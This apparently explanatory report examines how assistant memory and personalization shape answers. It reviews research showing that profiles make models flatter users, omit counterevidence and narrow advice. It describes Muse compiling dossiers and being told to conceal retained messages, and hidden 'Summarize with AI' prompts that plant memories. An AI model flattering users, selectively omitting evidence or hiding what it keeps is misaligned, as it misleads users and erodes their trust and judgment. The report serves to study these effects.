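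Memory can also affect the evidence an assistant finds. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT may use remembered details to word a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. If Marta's notes led the assistant to search for "flu shot side effects" instead of "flu shot benefits and risks", it could summarize the results faithfully and still give her a one-sided answer.

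### What ChatGPT had saved about its users

The best evidence of what memory contains comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The GDPR, the European data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The participants used this right to obtain their ChatGPT histories and gave them to the researchers, which is called data donation.

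The exported files record each time ChatGPT called the internal tool that stores memories. Dash and colleagues searched for these records and found 2,050 memory entries for 65 of the participants, an average of about 32 each. They traced each entry to the message that triggered it.

Users had apparently asked for only 84 of the entries. ChatGPT created the other 96 percent without a detected request, which OpenAI's policy allows. The researchers searched for requests using terms such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. The terms they list are all English, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. The true share of unrequested entries may therefore be somewhat lower, but it would still be a large majority unless the search missed a great many requests.

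GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the entries by content. It found personal data in 28 percent, but the legal definition of personal data is broad and includes names. The GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, are a better measure of sensitive information. Data in these categories, mostly about health, appeared in 151 entries (7 percent), and 35 of the 65 people had at least one such entry. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks. The researchers found only 84 save requests in total, so ChatGPT must have saved at least 67 of the 151 entries without a detected request. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers only 74 percent of the time on the legal categories.

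It agreed with them much more often on psychological information, 93 percent of the time. It found such information in 52 percent of entries. Much of this information is less intimate than it sounds, since nearly three quarters of these entries recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Others were more revealing, such as a note that a user feared failure in major career decisions.

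The entries most relevant to echo chambers are those about beliefs, and there were only 112. Even fewer recorded political opinions, roughly three of the 2,050 entries and about 2 percent of those in special categories. So if ChatGPT adapted its answers to these users' politics, it probably relied more on clues in their conversations than on saved entries. One of the belief entries that Dash and colleagues quote is about trust, and records that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT", partly because they had limited access to doctors.

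Most memory entries were accurate. GPT-4o classified 77 percent as restating or paraphrasing something in the user's history, 14 percent as following logically from it, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. When one person asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess. The comparison counted earlier memories as part of the user's history, so a mistaken entry could have made a later one look well supported.

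Dash and colleagues studied the system of separate notes, which OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories. Their 96 percent figure doesn't apply to the newer summaries, which ChatGPT compiles in the background whether or not the user asks.

### What current products store and show

By late 2026 the main assistants all had some form of memory, but they differed in where it came from and how much of it users could inspect. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude's memory is on by default on most plans for individuals, but saving sensitive topics is off by default. Claude is not supposed to store some information at all, such as criminal history and immigration status. Google makes the equivalent feature in its Gemini assistant optional and lets users choose which of their Google apps to connect.

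Personal agents go further, because they act for the user and read material the user never typed into a chat. OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September 2026 and in December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026). Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. When the user isn't giving it work, it reads their connected apps and looks for ways to help, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post on another software company's blog.

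Meta's agent, Muse, also came out in September. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined its internal instructions and found that it updates files every hour on the user and on people mentioned in the user's chats, messages and emails. The files cover shared interests, disputes and "tensions and alliances". Muse also tries to infer goals the user hasn't stated and notes which kinds of prompts work best on the user. Meta did not dispute the findings. If Marta used Muse and her sister emailed her to criticize the diet, Muse could record the email as a dispute between them, even if her sister had never used Muse.

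| Product | What it can draw on | What the user can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved notes, the user's instructions, files, connected apps such as Gmail | A summary, a list of sources under some answers, chats without personalization |
| Claude | Notes it saves by itself or on request, with separate memory for each project | Memory settings, including a switch for sensitive topics |
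| Gemini | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected Google apps | Which apps to connect, and an off switch for single chats |
| Dots | Apps the user connects | Which apps to connect, and rules for acting alone |
| Muse | Chats, messages, email and other connected accounts | The agent's own files, which users can open and copy |

Muse is in one way the most open of these products, since users can read the files that hold its notes and instructions. But TIME doubts that most users know they can. When someone tells Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to point that out.

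Deleting information from ChatGPT takes several steps. Deleting a chat doesn't delete the memories saved from it, so a user has to delete both, along with any copies in files or connected apps. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but doesn't delete the source. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that in July 2025 Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, found that deleted memories sometimes resurfaced.

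Some of what an assistant remembers may not come from the user. According to the same article, Microsoft's security researchers found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Someone who clicked the button could unknowingly tell their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If a seller of meat supplements did this to Marta, she might find the note, but only if she thought to check her memory list.

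Users can also try to avoid revealing personal information to the assistant. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that rewords questions before the user sends them. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with 36 questions, the researchers judged that the reworded versions still got useful answers about nine times in ten. The tool would help Marta less, because asking about an all-meat diet most evenings reveals her interest however she words the questions.

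### Why the memory list doesn't explain an answer

Even if Marta reads everything on her memory page, she can't tell how it affected the answer about the flu shot, partly because the page may be incomplete. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory summary as a high-level view that can omit details, and warns that the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. If Marta sends her sister a link to the conversation, her sister doesn't see those sources.

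Even a complete list would not be enough. It would show Marta `U`, but the effect of memory is the difference between the formula's probabilities with and without `U`. To see that difference, she would need to know what the assistant would have written without her notes, and the product normally gives only one answer. She also cannot find facts missing from that answer by reading it carefully, unless she already knows them.

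She could ask the assistant whether her notes influenced its answer. Google says that Gemini will try to explain which information it used, and that users can ask if it doesn't. But the model produces this explanation the way it produces any other text, by predicting likely words. The explanation may be correct, but it isn't a record of the calculation that produced the answer.

The better approach is a paired test, in which the user puts the same question to a model with and without their profile and compares the answers. ChatGPT has an unpersonalized setting for temporary chats, and Google lets Gemini users regenerate an answer without personalization. Neither option removes the influence of past training on ratings, which affects both answers equally. Gemini also still uses earlier messages from the same chat, so Marta would need to start a new one.

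A single comparison can easily mislead Marta, because the software picks words partly at random and its answers vary even when nothing about the user has changed. Suppose the assistant mentions the agencies' recommendation in 70 percent of answers without her notes and 40 percent of answers with them, which is a large effect. If she compares one answer of each kind, there is a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that only the answer without her notes mentions the recommendation. There is a 46 percent chance that the two answers match on this point, and a 12 percent chance that only the personalized answer mentions it, which would suggest that memory had made the assistant more forthcoming. To measure the effect with any confidence, she would have to repeat the comparison dozens of times and know in advance to look for the recommendation.

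## How adapted answers leave out opposing views

Researchers can run this kind of comparison thousands of times. In 2026, several teams did so to find out how personalization changes the text, separately from how it affects readers' beliefs.

### How a paired test works

A researcher starts with a question whose answer should depend little on the user's opinions, such as whether a healthy adult should get a flu shot. She sends it to a model a hundred times on its own and a hundred times together with Marta's notes, keeping the model and its settings the same. Then she labels every answer by a fixed rule, for example whether it mentions the health agencies' recommendation. Large tests produce too many answers for people to read, so another language model usually applies the rule and people check a sample of its labels. The effect of the notes is a subtraction:

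`effect = share of answers with the notes − share of answers without them`

Suppose 40 of the 100 personalized answers mention the recommendation, compared with 70 of the 100 ordinary ones. The effect is then −30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

Adding any text can change an answer, so careful studies include a control, such as a stranger's notes of the same length. If 65 of 100 answers mention the recommendation when the model has the stranger's notes, then about 5 points of the 30-point difference come from having any notes, and the other 25 come from the content of Marta's notes.

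The result also depends on the labeling rule, because a personalized answer can differ from an ordinary one in several ways that are easy to confuse. If Marta writes that flu shots work better in some years than in others, she is right, and the assistant's agreement is warranted. An answer can also change only in tone, for example by calling her question sensible and then giving the same facts. For a bubble, the important change is omitted counterevidence. An answer can leave out the agencies' recommendation even if its tone is cool and it agrees with nothing she has said.

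### Agreement with people who are in the wrong

Most of the studies measure unwarranted agreement, which overlaps with omission but isn't the same thing. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, sending 90 queries each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" The forum's readers had decided that the storyteller was at fault in each one. An answer counted as agreement sycophancy if it didn't hint at any fault.

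Each model answered without context, with a student's full conversation, and with a memory profile, a summary of the student made from that conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault 30 percent of the time without context, and memory profiles raised that rate by 45 percentage points. Profiles raised the rate by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 points for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's rate didn't change significantly with profiles but rose by 25 points with full conversations. The rate for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't change significantly with either.

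Some of these increases may have little to do with the user. When the researchers substituted unrelated conversations that contained no personal details, agreement sycophancy still rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini. Gemini's increase with the students' real conversations was only 12 points, so most of it could come from any long text placed before the question. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain part of their larger effect.

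For *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a larger test that didn't penalize models for appropriate agreement. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users and labeled the claims in them as false, contested or impossible to check, dividing the last group into grounded and distorted claims. A model failed only if it didn't challenge a claim that called for correction. The team tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus.

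Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. All 14 models showed an increase, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. GPT-5.2 was one of the 14, so the null result for GPT 5.1 doesn't mean that OpenAI's later models are unaffected.

The controls suggest that personal content caused the rise in inappropriate agreement. Giving the models another person's profile had little effect, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Long conversations with personal content raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the messages to invite agreement, so the 6.97-point figure measures how sensitive the models are, not how often they agree inappropriately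 in ordinary use.

### A warmer tone, and sometimes more criticism

A profile can also make an assistant more critical. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. They gave the models random profiles with details such as age, education and personality. A judge model then compared each personalized answer with an unpersonalized one and chose, for example, the more emotionally validating of the two. If personalization made no difference, the judge would choose the personalized answer half the time.

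The tone changed almost everywhere. On moral stories from the same Reddit forum, the judge found the personalized answer more validating in 64 percent of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 68 percent. But the models assigned blame the same way (50.3 percent). A study that treated warmth as a sign of agreement would have found sycophancy here, even though the verdicts were the same.

On requests for personal advice, the models were more likely to question the user's description of the problem when they personalized their answers. The judge found the personalized answer more accepting of the user's framing in only 27 percent of pairs, and eight of the nine models showed this shift toward questioning. Kelley and Riedl explain that the models used the profile to offer a different diagnosis. Personalization therefore doesn't always mean flattery, but an assistant can question a user's framing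 by pointing to their personality, without supplying any outside evidence.

In debates, by contrast, the models' replies were more open to the user's view with a profile in 73 percent of pairs. The models had first argued for an assigned position, and the user had then strongly disagreed. In ten-round debates with a single model, a profile alone didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often. The model abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from invented personal experience. Kelley and Riedl found that personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy on factual questions.

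Their results are milder than Jain and colleagues', perhaps partly because the profiles contained no opinions. A profile that lists someone as 45 and conscientious gives a model no view to repeat back to them. Marta's notes record that she distrusts official nutrition advice, a view her assistant could repeat.

### Answers that lean toward the user's views

Perspective sycophancy means adopting the user's viewpoint in an answer without being asked to. It resembles omission more than agreeing with the user does, because an answer written from one side tends to neglect the other. To measure it, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Students rated from 1 to 4 how closely the explanations matched their own politics, without knowing which ones the model had written with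 access to their conversations.

On average, the conversations made no significant difference, but they did when the model could work out what the student believed. Explanations came a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the model had guessed those views very accurately than when it had declined to guess. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45 percent of the students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71 percent. But the models had to describe a single policy in at most 100 words, so even an ordinary answer had to leave out the alternatives. The ratings measured how close each explanation was to the student's views, but not whether it left out an argument against the policy.

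Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, where they put the user's preference directly into the profile. When they reversed the preference, so that a user who had favored A now favored B, 94.8 percent of the answers also reversed. They chose questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, so at least one answer in each reversed pair was probably slanted.

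The difference between these results may come partly from how the model got its information about the user. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) conveyed users' age, gender or race to seven older models in six ways, including names, past conversations and explicit statements. Explicit statements produced stronger biases than subtler cues, and the choice of cue could change which groups the models seemed to treat differently. Paired tests that use a written profile may therefore overstate the effects when an assistant has only hints about the user.

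This criticism is weaker for memory, since saved notes are explicit statements. It still applies to politics, because the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues examined rarely recorded political opinions.

### Notes that keep the mistake and drop the correction

Memory software can discard counterevidence before the model writes anything. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial products that developers use to give a model memory. They generated conversations in which a user states a misconception, passed them through each product, and asked the model a related question. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer when it had answered correctly without any context.

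On science and medicine, GPT-5.2 switched 1.1 percent of the time when it had the whole earlier conversation, and between 2.6 and 3.7 percent of the time when it had only the extracted notes. The differences were far larger on moral questions, where the user had stated a principle that would excuse doing the wrong thing. GPT-5.2's rate there was 5.7 percent with the whole conversation, 18.1 percent with Zep's notes, 34.3 percent with MemOS's and 41.2 percent with Mem0's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6 percent with the conversation to 40.2 percent with Mem0's notes. All five models in the test became more sycophantic with memory.

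Bensal and colleagues trace much of this to what the products save. Mem0's standard instructions are to extract memories only from the user's messages, so it can store a false claim and discard the assistant's objection to it. With Mem0, the later error rate was similar whether the assistant had originally criticized the user's moral principle or supported it (42 and 44 percent). The rate fell to 7 percent if the user had accepted the criticism. Suppose Marta claimed in June that cholesterol is harmless and the assistant explained why most doctors disagree. A system like this could save her claim without the explanation.

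Accurate notes had an equally strong effect, moving the model toward correct answers. When the user had been right about a moral question and the model initially wrong, Mem0's notes led the model to the right answer 87 percent of the time.

Zep replied to an earlier version of the study in *Sycophancy is a design choice*. The company has a stake in the results, but its main objection is reasonable. The researchers had told the models to answer "based solely on the evidence in the memories", an instruction borrowed from tests of recall, and the models may just have been following it. Zep also points out that its product raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of moral questions from 44 to 52 percent in the earlier version.

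The later version partly addresses this. When a minimal instruction replaced the disputed one, the error rate on moral questions was still 27.7 percent with notes, compared with 12.6 percent with the full conversation. With the disputed instruction and the full conversation, it was 21.4 percent. Both the wording of the instruction and the content of the notes therefore affected the error rate.

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) found similar effects in *OP-Bench*, a test of six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. With memory, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false factual claims fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 89 to between 56 and 62. Memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 percent, but this result is less relevant because it combines sycophancy with irrelevant personal remarks and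 repetitive answers, and more than half of the questions test for repetition.

Short notes about a user generally changed answers more than the conversations they came from. This was true for three of Jain and colleagues' five models and in *Recalling Too Well*, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a larger effect from profiles than from conversations. One likely reason is where the notes appear in the model's input. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a long scientific conversation between the profile and the message, the profile's effect shrank by almost half. Notes also leave out the context of a remark. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), another memory test, describes the difficulty as deciding whether a remembered statement is evidence, background or something to ignore. A bare note like "User believes cholesterol is harmless" gives the model little basis for that decision.

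All of these studies used substitutes for the memory in consumer products. Jain and colleagues explain that researchers can't access ChatGPT's memory through the interface they use for large tests, so its effects could be weaker or stronger than those the studies found.

### Counting what is missing

Wang and colleagues came closest to measuring omission directly. They combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice and collected the options that models suggested to any of them, about 20 for each request. A language model then marked which options would be useful to each user, and people checked a sample of its choices. The researchers then counted how many of the useful options each answer included.

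GPT-5.4 included 87 percent of the options without a user profile and 34 percent with one. All 13 models included fewer options when given a profile, by 27 to 53 percentage points. The missing options varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which suggests that stereotypes played a part. Asking the models to consider first whether the profile was relevant recovered only a small part of the loss.

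The size of this effect is uncertain. Longer lists score higher on the measure, so an assistant that discusses four well-chosen options in depth scores worse than one that names fifteen. Models also supplied the original list, so an option that none of them produced can't count as missing. A separate analysis of 800 answers in the same paper seems to put the effect of a profile at only 5.5 points, which is hard to reconcile with the larger drops.

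Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used newer models and real conversations for *MemBubble*. They extracted preferences that people had expressed to chatbots, such as liking Python for one kind of programming, and asked the models for a recommendation in a different situation, such as a language for another kind of project. They asked each question ten times and grouped answers that made the same recommendation. GPT-6-Sol gave an average of 3.7 different recommendations per question without memory and between 2.2 and 2.8 with memory, depending on which of five memory systems it used.

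The number of groups doesn't show how evenly the answers are spread among them, so Tan and colleagues also calculated the entropy:

`H = −Σ p_j log2(p_j)`

Here `p_j` is the share of the ten answers that fall into group `j`, and `Σ` sums over all groups. If five answers recommend Python and five recommend Java, `H` is 1. If nine recommend Python and one recommends Java, there are still two groups, but `H` drops to 0.47. Memory reduced entropy by an average of 34 percent across six models, and the models that lost the most variety also recommended the user's known preference more often. Instructing the models to give diverse answers had little effect.

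The loss of variety came from the memory systems, and it was usually smaller when the history contained more unrelated conversations. Giving a model the user's full history didn't reduce variety on average. Some of the loss may serve users well, since a person who likes Python may want to hear about Python again.

*ReLay* (2026) tested a different task, plain-language summaries tailored to a reader's profile, and recorded no case in which GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 reinforced the reader's bias. A model summarizing a given text may have less freedom to leave things out than one giving open-ended advice.

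| Study | Newest models tested | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Answers that found no fault with the user, and closeness to the user's politics |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus | Failures to challenge claims that called for correction |
| Kelley and Riedl | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 | Tone, acceptance of the user's framing, openness in debate |
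| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Resistance to false claims, irrelevant remarks, repetition |
| Bensal and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Correct answers that changed to the user's wrong one |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Useful options included in advice |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-6-Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash | Different recommendations in ten attempts |

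The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any of these, but newer models don't reliably do better. GPT-6-Sol lost more variety than the other five models in its test, though it also started with the most.

### From narrower advice to a bubble

Only the last two studies in the table count missing content, and they count options and recommendations, such as programming languages, rather than the relevant voices that an epistemic bubble leaves out. None of the seven studies reports, among its main results, how many opposing arguments or sources disappear from an answer when the model has information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme has a category for answers that leave out relevant concerns, but their headline rate combines it with other failures. Weeber and colleagues rated political texts on a scale where a score at either end means the text mentions no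 opposing view, but they averaged the ratings, which hides how many texts were completely one-sided.

In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns people who outsource their thinking to a chatbot that "you may find yourself in an echo chamber that you can't escape". This warning goes beyond his data, because his experiment didn't test whether the students missed opposing arguments or came to distrust other sources.

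Wang and colleagues' method could test for a bubble with little change. Specialists could list the main arguments and findings on each side of a question. Researchers could then count how many appear in answers of equal length, with and without a profile, and record which sources the answers cite. Without such a count, the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that personalization can narrow advice and make many models less likely to correct their users. That makes an epistemic bubble around a single user plausible, but these studies haven't demonstrated one.

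Even a large drop in the number of opposing arguments might not create a bubble, because people ask more than once. If each personalized answer has a 40 percent chance of mentioning the flu-shot recommendation, and the answers are independent, Marta has a 92 percent chance of seeing it at least once in five answers (1 − 0.6⁵). If the chance per answer is 5 percent, hers falls to 23 percent. To keep her in a bubble, the assistant would have to leave out the recommendation almost every time, and she would have to miss it everywhere else too. The most worrying finding is therefore Tan and colleagues' result that the share of questions on which all ten answers amounted to the same recommendation rose from 6 percent without memory to 34 percent with it.

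## What agreeable answers do to a user's beliefs

A user who gets the same recommendation every time may take the repetition for confirmation, and each agreeable answer can then lead to another. Suppose Marta asks whether an all-meat diet could be good for some people. The assistant replies that some people do report feeling better on it, and she grows a little more confident. She then asks why the diet makes people feel better, assuming that it does. An answer that accepts this assumption will list causes and leave out doubts. A few weeks later she asks how long the diet will take to repair her gut, now assuming that her gut is damaged and that the diet will repair it. Each answer may be a reasonable reply to its question, but Marta assumes more each time she asks, and she has checked none of her assumptions.

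### What five agreements are worth

How confident Marta should become depends on how often the assistant would have agreed with her if she were wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it agrees with a claim like hers 90 percent of the time when the claim is true and 80 percent of the time when it is false. Marta thinks it would agree with a false claim only 30 percent of the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who is 50 percent confident has odds of 1. Each agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

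`chance of agreement if the claim is true / chance of agreement if it is false`

Marta takes the ratio to be 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. If she starts at 50 percent confidence, one agreement raises her to 75 percent, two to 90 percent, and five to 99.6 percent (odds of 3⁵, or 243 to 1). But the true ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so five independent answers would justify only about 64 percent (odds of about 1.8 to 1). If the later answers merely repeat the first, the five count as one, and she should be 53 percent confident. Nguyen calls treating such repeats as independent evidence "bootstrapped corroboration". The right figure for Marta is probably nearer 53 percent than 64, because the same model wrote all five answers from the same notes.

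She is unlikely to notice the mistake. If her claim is false, the assistant will still agree all five times in about a third of cases (0.8⁵), even if its answers are independent. She thinks this would happen in about one case in 400.

Now suppose her doctor shows her a trial whose result is ten times more likely if the diet is unhealthy than if it is healthy, and she accepts this. Her confidence falls from 99.6 percent to 96. If she had started at 64 percent, the same trial would have lowered it to 15. She has given the trial its full weight, even though her doctor may think that nothing can move her. Two more trials like it would bring her confidence down to about 20 percent. In epistemic closure, no number of trials would be enough, because the user also has a reason to discount them. Agreement alone can make her badly overconfident, but it doesn't produce closure without such a reason.

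### Reasonable users and selected evidence

Marta's only error in this example is misjudging how readily the assistant agrees. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that a similar mistake can mislead someone who otherwise reasons perfectly.

They treat sycophancy as a biased way of choosing examples. A user sees some initial evidence, guesses at the pattern behind it and tells a chatbot the guess. An unbiased chatbot would ignore the guess and reply with examples drawn from the world, and over many examples the user would approach the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if the guess were right. If the user takes these for ordinary examples, then:

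`average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)`

Here `h` is any hypothesis, `d₀` is the initial evidence and `d₁` is the chatbot's example. The left-hand side is the probability that users give the hypothesis after they see the example, averaged over all the guesses they might make and examples they might get in reply. It equals the right-hand side, which is the probability they gave the hypothesis before they saw the example, so on average the example brings users no closer to the truth.

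Individual users fare worse than the average suggests. Suppose the initial evidence leads 100 people to think explanation A is 70 percent likely and explanation B 30 percent likely. Seventy of them tell the chatbot A and thirty tell it B, and the chatbot then gives each person a long series of examples that fit the explanation they named. At the end, seventy are almost certain of A and thirty of B. The group's average confidence in A is still 70 percent, so someone who looked only at averages would conclude the chatbot had no effect.

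Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". A GPT-5.1 chatbot then showed them more sequences that obeyed the rule. The sequence 8-10-12 would support the guess "goes up by two", while 2-8-14 would disprove it. Participants made three guesses in all and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100.

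| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The chatbot in the last row had no instructions to agree, yet it had much the same effect as the one told to confirm every guess. In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about choosing sequences, and 11.8 percent of participants found the rule. The choice of examples therefore seems to have made participants less likely to find the rule, with or without flattery.

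The puzzle took about five minutes and had no consequences, so people may be more careful when a question concerns their health. Even among people given random sequences, seven in ten failed to find the rule. This group was also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating (16 percent, against 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which makes the comparison of confidence less exact. The chatbot responded only to guesses made during the game and had no profile of the player, so the experiment tested the effect of agreement but not of personalization.

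### Simulated delusions

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates longer conversations to study delusional spirals, in which a series of exchanges leaves someone dangerously sure of an outlandish belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies real ones. In the simulation, a user who starts out undecided about whether vaccines are safe talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current confidence. The chatbot looks at two pieces of news and reports one. It either picks at random or replies sycophantically, with whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if it has to invent it.

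Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy, in an imaginary world where vaccines are safe. They counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure that vaccines were dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always gave the sycophantic reply. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

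Restricting the chatbot to true reports made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. In each round of the simulation, the chatbot reports one of two pieces of news, each with a 60 percent chance of being reassuring and a 40 percent chance of being alarming. An impartial chatbot picks at random, so it reports alarming news in 40 percent of rounds, and the user gradually learns that vaccines are safe. But if she has said vaccines are dangerous and the chatbot reports alarming news whenever it can, she hears alarming news in 64 percent of rounds (1 − 0.6²). Every report is true, but she thinks the chatbot picked it at random, so the evidence appears to favor danger. Omission, which the paired tests have begun to measure, would be enough to mislead her.

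Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how much from its replies. This user fell into spirals far less often. The risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy, because the user could easily recognize a chatbot that nearly always agreed as sycophantic. A chatbot limited to true reports harmed this user more than one that could invent them, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication. Chandra and colleagues also cite a real user, Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. His spiral continued even after he eventually suspected his chatbot of sycophancy.

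The chatbot is the simulated user's only source of information, so the simulation starts with her in a complete bubble and can't show how one would form. It also doesn't include a stored profile of her. Chandra and colleagues argue that if even an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. This doesn't quite follow, because ordinary people are also stubborn. Someone who ignores most of what a chatbot writes will learn less from it than an ideal reasoner would, but will also be harder to mislead.

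### Advice about real quarrels

The largest experiments on people concern personal conflicts. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. The models, all now superseded, included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several that anyone can download. On average, they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, all by writers whom the forum's readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

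Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such answers. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behavior or disapproved of it. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on their sense of being right were larger, at 1.5 and 2 points. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read endorsing ones.

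Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison because, when they tried one, people often read the neutral answers as approval. Their experiments therefore show that endorsement and criticism lead to different judgments, but not how much of the one-point gap came from endorsement raising people's confidence and how much from criticism lowering it. If most of it came from criticism, the loop Marta is in would be weaker than the full gap suggests, though she would also be missing a useful corrective.

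The effects on trust are more directly relevant to echo chambers. People rated the endorsing chatbot 6 to 9 percent more trustworthy and often described it as objective or fair, although it had merely taken their side. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. The first group trusted the writer more, but the reply changed both groups' judgments equally.

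These experiments also tested agreement alone, and the endorsing chatbot would have endorsed any user. In an exploratory analysis, however, Cheng and colleagues found that endorsing answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so agreement and omission occurred together. In personal conflicts, an assistant also depends almost entirely on what the user tells it. Marta's assistant could look up a trial of her diet, but it has no independent source on what her sister said at dinner.

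### From a stronger opinion to a more loaded question

The loop also requires agreement to change what people ask next. The best evidence for this step comes from an experiment in the first year of chatbots that could search the web. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 people to research a disputed topic, such as whether the government should forgive student debt, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a GPT-4 chatbot. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents.

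Sharma and colleagues sorted the queries by the side they favored. Queries supporting the person's own view exceeded those opposing it by 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and by 15 to 16 points with the chatbot. People typed keywords into the search engine but wrote to the chatbot in full sentences, which left more room for opinion. One participant told the chatbot that college was "disgusting overpriced and greedy" before asking about loan forgiveness.

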